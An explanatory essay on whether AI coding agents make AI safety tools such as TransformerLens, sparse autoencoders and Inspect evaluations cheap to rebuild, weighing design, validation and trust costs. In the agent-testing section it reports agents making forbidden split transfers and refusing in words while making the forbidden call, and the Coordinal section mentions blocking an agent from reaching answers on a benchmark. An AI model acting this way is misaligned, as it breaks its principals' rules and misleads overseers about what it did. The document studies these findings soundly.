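# Whether AI coding agents make AI safety tools cheap to rebuild

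## Safety tools, and what a change of paradigm does to them

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause harm, whether through misuse, error or goals their developers never intended, and of how to prevent it. Much of this work involves looking inside models or testing what they do, and both need software. *Safety tooling* is the software, data and trained components that researchers use to study, test or monitor AI models for safety. It goes out of date quickly because developers keep changing how they build, train and use models. A tool made for last year's models may crash on this year's, or run without errors but produce numbers that no longer mean the same thing.

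Since 2025 some researchers have argued that a broken safety tool matters less than it did, because AI systems can now write software with little human help and a team could have one write a new version. Others reply that the money and time went mainly into knowing what to build, showing that it measures the right thing, and giving other people reason to rely on it, rather than into writing the code. The answer affects how funders and research groups decide which tools deserve the extra work of building them to last.

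### A library for looking inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a long list of numbers. A stack of layers revises these lists, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. The intermediate numbers are called activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately.

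*Interpretability* is the study of these internal computations to explain or predict a model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that interpretability matters for safety because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, and because methods that work on behaviour alone can fail if a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

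TransformerLens, a free library that the researcher Neel Nanda created, is a standard tool for this work. It places *hooks* at fixed points in a model's computation, where researchers can attach code that copies or changes the activations. For example, a researcher can give GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI, the words "The quick brown fox" and get back both its prediction and its stored activations, such as the attention pattern of the first layer. The researcher can then run the model again and replace one activation with one recorded on a different prompt. If the prediction changes accordingly, that is evidence that the model was using the activation at that point.

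Activations are hard to read directly, because one number in the list tends to play a part in many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that splits a model's activations into more readable parts, called features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write it as two steps. The encoder turns an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers into a much longer list, $f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$, in which the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the original from that list, $\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$. Training minimises

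$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0,$$

that is, the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the number of entries that are not zero. Each surviving entry then stands for one direction in the model's activations, and with luck for one concept. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of the same work, shows a feature that lights up on phrases typical of online scams.

### A harness for testing what a model does

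The other example is a tool for studying models from outside. An *evaluation harness* is software that gives tasks to a model, runs its actions and scores the results. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, develops an open-source harness called *Inspect* with Meridian Labs. Inspect comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations. Each evaluation combines a dataset of inputs, a solver that gets the model to respond to them, and a scorer that grades the responses (UK AI Security Institute).

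A simple safety test for a chat model fits that structure easily. The dataset is a list of harmful requests. The solver passes each request to the model and collects the reply, and the scorer checks whether the reply is a refusal. A high refusal rate counts as a good result.

### What a tool consists of

Both examples have five layers, and a change in the models does not hit them equally.

| Layer | Interpretability library | Question-and-answer safety test |
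|---|---|---|
| Design | The same named hooks in every model; read, change, compare | Dataset, solver and scorer kept apart; a rule for what counts as failure |
| Code | The library's Python package | The harness, plus the script for this test |
| Trained or collected artefacts | Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use alongside the library | The harmful requests, and any human answers collected for comparison |
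| Record of validation | Checks that the library's outputs match the original model's | Evidence that the score tracks the danger it stands for |
| Users' trust | Projects that build on the library | Readers who act on the score |

Some of the layers hold *design knowledge*, meaning knowledge of what a tool should do, why its makers built it that way and where it gives misleading results. Most of this knowledge is in the design, but some is only in people's heads.

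*Validation* here means showing that a tool measures what it claims to measure, which is more than showing that it runs without errors.

### A new architecture under the library

In this debate, a *paradigm shift* is a change in model architecture, training method or use that breaks existing tools or makes them measure the wrong thing. Even a difference in names can break a tool. Dumas (2025) points out in *nnterp*, a paper on a smaller interpretability library, that code reaches the layers of GPT-2 through `model.transformer.h` and those of Meta's LLaMA through `model.model.layers`. Code written for one fails on the other, though the failure is visible.

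Some library updates break tools silently, which is worse than a visible failure. Most open models run on a shared library from the company Hugging Face. In version 4.54, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return their activations directly instead of as the first item in a package. A script that still takes the first item can now get the activations for only the first prompt in a batch, without raising an error. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. His own library caught the problem on the first day because it runs checks whenever it loads a model, such as whether attention weights sum to one and whether interventions affect the output. He describes these as sanity checks that can still miss subtle errors.

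New architectures are a larger version of the same problem, and there are many. Raschka (2026), in *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*, logged Meta's Muse Spark Open on 16 October 2026 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the day after. Until version 3, TransformerLens supported each architecture by rewriting it inside the library's own single implementation of a transformer. In the release announcement, *TransformerLens 3.0*, the library's maintainer, Larson (2026), calls adding models the "single biggest pain point" of the old design, because every architecture took a lot of work, any departure from the original was a possible bug, and support lagged behind the field. Version 3 wraps the Hugging Face model without changing it. For each architecture, someone writes an *adapter*, a short description of which part of the model corresponds to which standard hook. The release supported 48 architectures,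 compared with roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.

The design of TransformerLens barely changed, though the code underneath is largely new. According to its migration guide, a typical notebook needs a new import line, a new loading call and at most one other new call. The commands for running a model and for storing or changing its activations stay the same.

That further call matters because the old version adjusted a model's weights on loading, in ways that made some analyses easier, and the new one does so only if the user asks. Someone who forgets will get different numbers from the same analysis, with no error message. Results from the old version therefore don't validate the new code, and the maintainers had to validate it again with a test suite that compares each adapter's outputs with the original model's. The tolerance in such comparisons depends on the architecture.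 Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that a tiny numerical error can send a token to a different sub-network and so lead to a much larger error.

The design does not fully transfer to Mamba models, which carry information along the text in a running internal state and have no attention step, so a hook on the attention pattern has nothing to attach to. Larson describes the support for Mamba and Mamba-transformer hybrids as rough, proof-of-concept work, and Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. When an architecture only rearranges familiar parts, the old ideas need new code to connect them to the model, but when it computes differently, someone has to decide what researchers should look at.

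Trained artefacts fare worst. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in one model, so a new model generation needs new ones. For the first Gemma Scope suite, which covered its Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind (2024) used computing power equal to about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. When Gemma 3 arrived, the company trained another suite, which involved storing about 110 petabytes and training over a trillion parameters. The second suite was also more ambitious, so the new model doesn't account for all of the growth. Smaller changes to a model require less work. For the chat-tuned versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues adjusted the autoencoders they had trained on the base models, which was quicker than starting afresh and kept the two sets comparable.

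TransformerLens kept its users' trust through the rewrite, but this took the maintainers work. A commenter on the funding site Manifund counted over 500 public code repositories that rely on it, which is why the new version still accepts the old hook names. The funding request there sought $10,000 for two months of then maintainer Bryce Meyer's time, which was meant to bring the project to a beta version, and $3,000 for a helper. It set a goal of $30,000 to cover the rest of 2025. The maintainers held back the full release until the new version could do what the old one did. It came out in April 2026, after what Larson described as more than a year of design work.

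### A test for chatbots, applied to agents

The question-and-answer test is weakened by a change in how models are used, not in their internals. An AI *agent* is a model that acts by calling tools. The result of each call goes back into its prompt, and it uses that result to choose its next step. A chatbot's bad answer does nothing until a person acts on it, whereas an agent's bad tool call can do harm directly, for example by transferring money. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) describes this as a move from content safety to behavioural safety.

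The old test still runs on such a model, but it doesn't measure what people now worry about. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two open models the same prompts and rules, with and without tools, in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting payments to get round the limit. Asked in chat to move $2,000, a model declined and cited the limit. With a transfer tool, it sent $1,000 twice. Llama 3.1 broke no rules in its text answers under any kind of pressure tested. With tools, it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 85% of cases where the request was ambiguously worded, and in 63% with no added pressure. The paper's abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models, but its results show Mistral 7B giving rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of cases. These are older and fairly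 small models tested on a single kind of task, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

The mismatch itself shows up in stronger models. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scored the final text and the tool calls of each run separately. In some runs the model refused the request in words but made the forbidden call anyway, and a scorer that reads only the reply would mark those runs as safe. Even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised, 219 such cases remained across the six models. They made up only a few per cent of the runs under those instructions, and the scenarios included deliberate attempts to trick the model.

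The harness keeps its design and code, but the test content inside it fails for agents, which is nearly the reverse of what happened to the library. In May 2024, the front page of *Inspect*, from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), listed prompt engineering, tool use, multi-turn dialogue and grading by models. Inspect has since added agents and a sandboxing system that runs untrusted model code in isolation, but it still builds tests from datasets, solvers and scorers. The list of harmful requests remains a fair test of a chatbot, but to test an agent, somebody has to write situations with tools, a state that the tools can change, and a rule for which changes count as harm. The evidence that the old scores were meaningful does not carry over to the new test.

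The replacements are much larger. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 behavioural tests. Of these, 34 run in sandboxes and 24 measure only safety, so an agent that refused all work could presumably do well on those 24. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tries to fix this with 2,787 families of executable tasks, validated by people, that score whether an agent finishes its authorised work as well as whether it avoids harm. No system in that study reliably did both.

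After a change of paradigm, people can keep trusting a safety tool when the reason for trusting it no longer holds. For example, if someone cites a chatbot's refusal rate as evidence about an agent, no software error will warn them that the rate was measured on a different kind of system.

### What coding agents can now do

The loop that invalidated the old test also makes it conceivable to rewrite tools with little effort. A *coding agent* is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. A person gives it a task, such as making a library work with a new model. The agent reads the relevant files, writes a change and runs the tests. The output, including any error messages, is added to its prompt, and it revises the code and reruns the tests until they pass or it gives up.

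By late 2026 AI coding agents could handle long tasks, though often with human help. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, for a model to complete it half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks cannot measure reliably beyond that. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, though nobody outside the company has checked this figure. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks at OpenAI still needed a human to step in.

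Coding agents have begun to affect safety tooling. In April, Larson announced a tool for drafting TransformerLens adapters with Claude. A later batch of changes to the library, with Claude Fable 5 credited as co-author, added more than twenty adapters, most with a recorded comparison against the original model. For several of the largest models, the comparison used a tiny stand-in, and the real models still need to be checked on larger hardware.

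An adapter is code, and its output can be checked against the Hugging Face model. A sparse autoencoder still needs petabytes of data, and a test of agents still needs someone to decide what counts as harm. It is therefore unclear how much of the cost of rebuilding these tools would disappear if writing the code became nearly free.

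## The case that rebuilding is now cheap

Anyone who thinks that a team can now rebuild a broken safety tool cheaply is relying on several claims at once:

- Writing code was a large part of what the tool cost.
- Coding agents have already cut that part sharply.
- Agents keep improving, so next year's rewrite will cost less than this year's.
- Paradigm shifts come so often that most tools will need a rewrite anyway.

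If all of this holds, some of the effort that goes into making tools last is wasted. The strong conclusion is that durability hardly matters any more, so a team should write whatever works on this year's models and discard it when the models change. The moderate conclusion is that durability matters less than it did, so a team should put less effort into it.

Some arithmetic shows how much more the strong conclusion needs. Let $c$ be the share of a tool's original cost that went into code, and let $k$ be the factor by which agents have cut the cost of code. Rebuilding the tool then costs

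$$(1 - c) + \frac{c}{k}$$

of what it cost the first time. If code was half of the cost and agents make it ten times cheaper, the rebuild costs 55% of the original. If code was 90% of the cost, the rebuild costs 19%. These figures are only illustrations, but even free code leaves $1 - c$ to pay. The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, since it charges the team again for everything other than code. TransformerLens kept its hook names and its way of working through a rewrite of most of its code. So the strong conclusion needs either a $c$ close to one or a tool whose other parts mostly carry over.

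Frequent shifts in AI help the case for rebuilding less than one might expect. Suppose that building a tool to last takes extra work $D$ now and saves work $S$ at each later shift. Over $n$ shifts, the extra work is worthwhile if $nS > D$. Easier rewriting lowers $S$, but frequent shifts raise $n$, which favors building tools to last. Shifts count against durability only when they break the durable version too, as the move from chatbots to agents would have broken even the best-engineered refusal test.

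### Who holds which part of the argument

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, comes close to claiming that writing code took most of the effort, though only for some kinds of work. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) separates automating a procedure that people have already designed from automating research itself, including the ideas. Hobbhahn thought that AI could already take over many designed procedures, but he was much more sceptical about research. In interpretability, he describes work such as trying out different versions of the function $\sigma$ in a sparse autoencoder as "mostly execution blocked". He expects inventing a new interpretability paradigm to be very hard to automate, because it needs theoretical insight as well as good execution, and because the field has struggled for about five years to work out how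 to judge a new approach.

For evaluations, he similarly imagines agents continuously building and improving complex test environments from a high-level description, while people decide which threats the tests should cover. He also guesses that building evaluations is a narrower skill than AI research in general, so agents might master it a model generation earlier.

Hobbhahn also accepts that tools won't last. He expects AI systems as good as top human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete, or "bitter-lessoned", after the observation in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake hand-built ones. But he thinks people should build the tools now. With a head start of a few months or years, each new generation of AI could immediately help make the next one safer, and he would want that even if the tools were worthless afterwards. A tool's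 short life is therefore a reason not to polish it, but by Hobbhahn's reasoning it is not necessarily a reason to avoid building it.

*Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for people entering AI safety, goes further. It tells participants in a 30-hour research project to leave all the coding to agents, because they could otherwise spend hours on experiments that AI can code in minutes. It advises them to practise research taste instead, meaning choosing experiments and hypotheses worth testing. To check that the code does what they intended, they should ask the same model to summarise it and keep questioning the model until they are confident, which assumes that agents can help with checking code as well as writing it. This is sensible advice for a beginner's project that nobody else will build on, but we can learn much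 less from it about a library that hundreds of projects depend on.

Some of the evidence that agents already speed up interpretability work is hearsay. In the comments on a 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one person relayed a remark by Neel Nanda, the creator of TransformerLens. Nanda had said that AI meant his interpretability trainees in MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, were "already going way faster". The commenter added that AI was particularly helpful for that kind of project. Another reader objected that AI's effect on software engineering was far more limited, but neither gave a measurement.

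In another exchange under the same post, a commenter reasoned that once agents can reliably do tasks of a certain length, a coordinating program could split any longer project into pieces of that length, so the limit on the length of well-specified tasks might suddenly disappear. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that most tasks would split into eight-hour pieces. If so, agents might be able to rewrite a whole library soon after they can rewrite its individual modules. That depends on whether the pieces can be done separately, and METR's work on programmers gives some reason to doubt that they can.

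The software developer Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog on programming with AI, comes closest to the conclusion about durability. Willison (2026) describes people who use coding agents to reverse-engineer devices in their homes. This was always possible, but few people wanted to commit to repairing the code whenever the manufacturer changed the undocumented interface. He argues that because code now takes so little effort to write, the prospect of maintaining it, or throwing it away and starting again, puts people off much less.

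A researcher who writes code for somebody else's model is in a similar position, since the developer can change the model without asking. But the owner of a broken home automation notices when the lights stay off, while Llama and Qwen users got no such warning when their interpretability scripts began to read the wrong activations. Willison was not writing about safety research, and his reasoning fits best where failure is obvious and affects only the person who wrote the code.

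In July 2025, a group that had been trying to get agents to run interpretability experiments advised colleagues to consider postponing engineering-heavy projects until agents improve. Instead of spending seven months on one large project, a team might finish ten small ones in six months and then complete the large one in another two with better agents. The group made an exception for large projects that would substantially help other work. They had also found that agents made much larger mistakes with specialist interpretability packages than with common machine-learning software, presumably because the models had seen little code that uses those packages. This weakens the case that safety tools in particular are cheap to rebuild, at least with the models of mid-2025.

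None of these people makes the whole argument that durability matters less for safety tools. The argument combines premises that different people hold for different reasons.

### Coordinal

Coordinal Research, a startup that ran from late 2024 to early 2026, is a useful test of what a small team can do when code is easy to produce. It set out to build a platform for automated safety research. A researcher would type a request, such as replicating a paper's result with one change, and the system would set up an isolated computer, write the code, run the experiments and return a report with a record that people could inspect. One founder did most of the building, with two successive co-founders, and the company raised $125,000 in 2025.

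Coordinal's founder estimates that the final codebase had about 350,000 lines, and that the total written and discarded over eighteen months was probably closer to a million. Agents wrote most of the web application. The founder had built a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent, before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, which made the scaffold redundant. Claude Code later added a feature that in effect duplicated a program for managing several agents on separate copies of a project. Other companies' products had counterparts to several of Coordinal's tools for overseeing agents.

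In early 2026 the founder made a final push in two areas. One was RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. In a month, using about $30,000 of computing, the system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, on a scale where 1 matches a reference solution. The underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4, stayed the same, so the gains came from improving the software around it. Some of that work was blocking the agent's access to the correct answers and fixing bugs in the scoring scripts. By the time the founder wrote about the results, newer models already matched or beat them.

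The other part of the project was the application that researchers would use. In mid-February the founder showed it to a friend, who couldn't work out the interface because it had too many settings and didn't make clear how large a project to enter. The founder realised that the product was much further from ready than it had seemed, and decided not to continue without new funding. In April, Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, turned down a $1 million budget, citing a lack of research experience.

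Parts of this story support the case that rebuilding is now cheap. A tiny team wrote and threw away several hundred thousand lines of code, which the founder thinks would otherwise have taken three different specialists. General-purpose products kept replacing Coordinal's components within months, so extra effort to make those components durable would mostly have been wasted.

Other parts of Coordinal's experience count against this case. A million lines of code did not produce something a friend could use, and the founder mainly regrets trying to do too much, showing the work to too few people, and raising too little money. More than half of the $125,000 went on computing and contractors. The RE-Bench scores were meaningful only because the founder had blocked ways for the agent to cheat. AI companies and the makers of agent frameworks replaced Coordinal's tools, and they had commercial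 reasons to build the same general features. The founder concluded that outsiders should expect this and not compete. A company has less reason to sell a new library for reading activations whenever architectures change, so a safety team would still have to do that rebuild itself.

Coordinal is one failed company, and the only account of its failure here is its founder's. Two co-founder splits, slow grant decisions and burnout would have hurt it regardless of how much code cost to write.

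### Did agents speed anyone up?

An obvious objection is that AI made programmers slower when somebody finally measured it. The measurement comes from Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, about two hours long on average, from large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on it. The effect they estimated was

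$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1,$$

so a negative $S$ would mean that AI saved time. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the random assignment, AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into several.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed, though they could not completely rule out that the experiment itself had distorted the result.

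Joel Becker, one of the researchers, later discussed the likely causes in a talk, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (2025). Someone who knows a codebase well may already know the solution, so explaining the task to an AI takes longer than typing the answer. Generated code also needs checking, and Becker guesses that it might have to be right 95–99% of the time before developers could accept it without much inspection. He adds that subtasks depend on one another, so if an AI does the first half of a job quickly but cannot do the second, the person may have to work out what it did before continuing, and may lose the time saved. Cutting a long project into eight-hour pieces runs into the same problem.

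The developers in the trial were in much the same position as a maintainer who adds an architecture to a mature library, but not as a researcher who writes a new tool from scratch or repairs one that somebody else has abandoned. Becker thinks that AI did help him in smaller projects where he had less expertise. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the 19% is now mainly of historical interest. The finding that developers misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by about 40 percentage points has lasted better.

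METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. They warned against relying on these numbers because many developers would not take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One developer avoided issues that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

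These gaps probably make the estimate a lower bound, and they matter a great deal for safety tools because rewriting a broken library is the sort of long, tedious job that a developer would keep out of such an experiment. So the second study doesn't show how much agents speed up a rewrite, and neither study proves that agents don't help. Experiments that measure rewrites directly are better evidence.

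### What people report about their own work

Because trials are this difficult, much of the evidence since then comes from surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much more *valuable* AI had made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the gap may be that people use AI for extra work they would otherwise have skipped, such as METR's example of a researcher building an interactive dashboard for data that did not really need one. Similarly, a researcher who rebuilds five tools in a week has saved less than five tools' worth of work if three were not worth having.

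METR had reasons to think even the lower figures were too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the questions about value. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from random.

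Reported gains can also shrink as a project develops. An interpretability researcher on a team that splits a model's weights into simpler parts estimated that better software around existing AI models could speed up the team's work by three to five times. Two months later, the researcher estimated a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times for the project's current stage. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Experiments that used to take under an hour now took more than three, the measures of success were less clear, and more of the work was deciding which variants were worth trying. The researcher still stood by the first estimate for the earlier stage, when the work was mostly implementing and comparing small variations.

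The largest reported gains come from inside an AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on internal data and staff interviews. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company to the same degree.

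METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Progress in model capabilities doesn't measure the cost of rebuilding a tool, but the gap between the twelvefold figure and METR's twofold estimate is a reason not to infer that cost from how fast programmers feel they are working.

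Thomas Kwa of METR has offered one explanation for gaps of this kind, though he notes that some colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. If that other work used to take half of the time, output can at most double. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found such a bottleneck across 718 firms, where code review offset part of the gains from agents.

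The same limit applies to a safety tool. If code was half of its original cost and agents make code twelve times cheaper, a rebuild that must repeat all the other work costs 54% of the original. If agents made code a hundred times cheaper, the rebuild would still cost 50.5%.

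## The case that code was never the scarce part

One can accept that agents have made code nearly free and still doubt that safety tools have become cheap to rebuild. There are three separate claims behind the doubt:

- Design knowledge is scarce. For any given safety tool, few people have it.
- Validation is scarce. Agents produce code and results faster than people can check them.
- Trust is scarce. Other people rely on a tool because of its record or because somebody answers for it, and a new version may have neither.

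Design, validation and trust can each be scarce without the others. The design of a sparse autoencoder fits in two equations that anyone can copy, but it is hard to show that its features match concepts the model uses. A system for recording activations from a model spread over hundreds of chips may take rare skill to design, yet it is easy to check by comparing the recorded numbers with the model's own. A company may have a well-designed, carefully validated internal tool that outsiders have no reason to trust because they cannot inspect it.

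The claims also split up the $1 - c$ of the earlier formula, the part of a tool's cost that was not code. Leave aside the computing power for trained artefacts, and suppose that design, validation and earning trust took shares $d$, $v$ and $t$. If a rewrite has to repeat a fraction $r$ of each, the rebuild costs

$$\frac{c}{k} + r_d\,d + r_v\,v + r_t\,t.$$

When the old design carries over, as most of TransformerLens' did, $r_d$ is close to zero.

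### What programmers know beyond the code

The best-known argument that design knowledge is scarce comes from Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up while writing the program. He called this understanding a theory, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

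Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different machine, so group A gave them the annotated program, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. Several major parts of group B's plans still ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length, and instead used patches that would have ruined the simplicity of the design. When members of group A reviewed the plans, they saw this instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

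Naur thought better documentation could not have closed the gap. To change a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He held that nobody can write down rules for recognising such resemblances, any more than for recognising a face or a tune. People acquire the knowledge by working alongside those who have it, much as they learn a musical instrument. On this view a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice the loss only when somebody needs a change and nobody knows how to make it well. That delay is a problem for a safety tool, because people can keep citing its numbers after the last person who knew their limits has left.

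Fred Brooks reached a similar conclusion in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He divided the difficulty of software into an essential part, working out a precise set of interlocking concepts, and an accidental part, expressing those concepts in a programming language and getting the program to run. He thought the hard part was "deciding what to say, not saying it". He pointed out that removing every accidental task would not make programmers ten times as productive unless those tasks took up at least nine-tenths of their effort. The rebuild formula sets the same kind of limit, with $c$ in place of Brooks's accidental share.

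Brooks's accidental share is probably smaller than $c$, though, because some hours that look like coding are really design. People writing code also make decisions, such as what the program should do with an unexpected input. Agents now make many of these small decisions too, whether or not anyone asked them to.

Brooks didn't expect AI to bring a large gain, but he was thinking of the speech recognition and rule-based expert systems of the 1980s. His forecast therefore doesn't apply to coding agents, though his division of the work still does.

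### The design of TransformerLens

TransformerLens is a useful case for both arguments because its design moved between organisations without its code. It descends from Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool whose probes worked much as hooks do in TransformerLens. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes about 1,000 lines of code on top of the company's existing infrastructure. Nanda later left Anthropic, grew frustrated with the free tools available, and wrote TransformerLens, crediting Garçon's interface with inspiring its core features. Garçon's code depended heavily on Anthropic's own models and systems, so it would have been of little use outside, but Nanda could reuse the idea of the interface and his experience of working with it.

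Garçon's thousand lines of code matter less than the reasons for them, and Elhage and colleagues themselves thought the philosophy of the tool was more valuable than its details. A simpler tool might save every activation so that researchers could pick from them after the model has run, but a large model produces far too much data for that. Garçon therefore saved only what a researcher requested. It also let researchers send their own functions to the server that held the model. Such a function can find the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly by keeping a running top ten over millions of examples, which is orders of magnitude faster than sending every activation back to the researcher.

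Other design choices are easier to get wrong. One common analysis, direct logit attribution, takes the scores that a model gives to each possible next token, called logits, and credits part of each score to each component of the model. The model turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and adding the same constant to every $z_j$ leaves every $p_i$ unchanged. A component that raises all the scores equally therefore has no effect on the prediction, but an analysis of the raw weights would still give it credit. TransformerLens can remove this effect by subtracting the mean from the weights that produce the logits. It can also merge the learned parts of each normalisation step into the weights that follow, which leaves the model mathematically equivalent and lets the attribution take those parts into account. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge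 Compatibility Mode*, attribution on the raw Hugging Face weights gives "different (wrong)" results.

Suppose a team asks an agent to rebuild the library and check each model's output against Hugging Face's. A version with raw weights would pass that check, but researchers who used it for attribution would get wrong answers. Brooks argued more generally that even perfect verification shows only that a program meets its specification, and that much of the essential work is getting the specification right. The maintainers of TransformerLens test some models with both raw and processed weights for this reason.

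New architectures keep raising such questions. In most supported models, certain hooks read the activations before a normalisation step. OLMo 2 normalises at a different place in the layer, so the hooks with the same names must read something else. DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models compress some of the quantities used in attention, so the library doesn't offer the usual separate hooks for them. Somebody had to decide how to handle each of these cases, and running tests could not have settled it.

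The knowledge also passed between maintainers much as Naur described. Larson had worked with Bryce Meyer on earlier projects, followed Meyer's work on version 3 from the summer of 2025, and began contributing that autumn. Larson became the main maintainer in February 2026 and calls Meyer "an invaluable resource" during work on the release. Written documents alone might also have worked, but nobody tried to hand the project over that way.

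Some of the written design is also stored where a successor would not find it. A comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* mentions a plan for making the library's checks meaningful for Mamba-type models. The plan's listed location is a Claude Code plans folder in the user's home directory, so the plan was apparently on one developer's computer.

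### Can an agent work from a written design?

A rebuilder could answer that nearly all of these examples come from public documents. An agent can read the reasons for Garçon's probes, the warning about raw weights and the exceptions for OLMo 2 before it writes any code. Group B also had good documentation and missed what was in it, but an agent might follow such material more closely than people do. codepoetics takes this view in *Holding A Theory*, arguing that language models are "rather inhumanly good" at following the traces of a theory that programmers left in the code, while denying that a model has a theory of the program it works on.

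Ratfactor's *naur vs llms* argues that a model trained on what programmers wrote cannot have their theory of the program, because the text that theory-building produces is not the theory. The software engineer Sean Goedecke disagrees in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*. He points out that agents' logs show them forming hypotheses about how a system works, testing them and changing them. If GPT-5.4 answers questions about the system correctly, he doesn't much care whether its theory is a real one.

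Goedecke's practical standard seems the right one for a safety tool, because users need the hook to be in the right place, whatever kind of understanding went into placing it.

Goedecke rejects about 80% of what agents give him because it doesn't fit his understanding of the system. He reviews the rest carefully and uses about half, so roughly 10% of agent output ends up in his code. He thinks agents do well on common kinds of program but may struggle with truly unusual ones, which is a problem for interpretability tools. Agents also have to relearn a codebase every session. These are one programmer's estimates, but they suggest that somebody who knows the system still has to choose what to keep.

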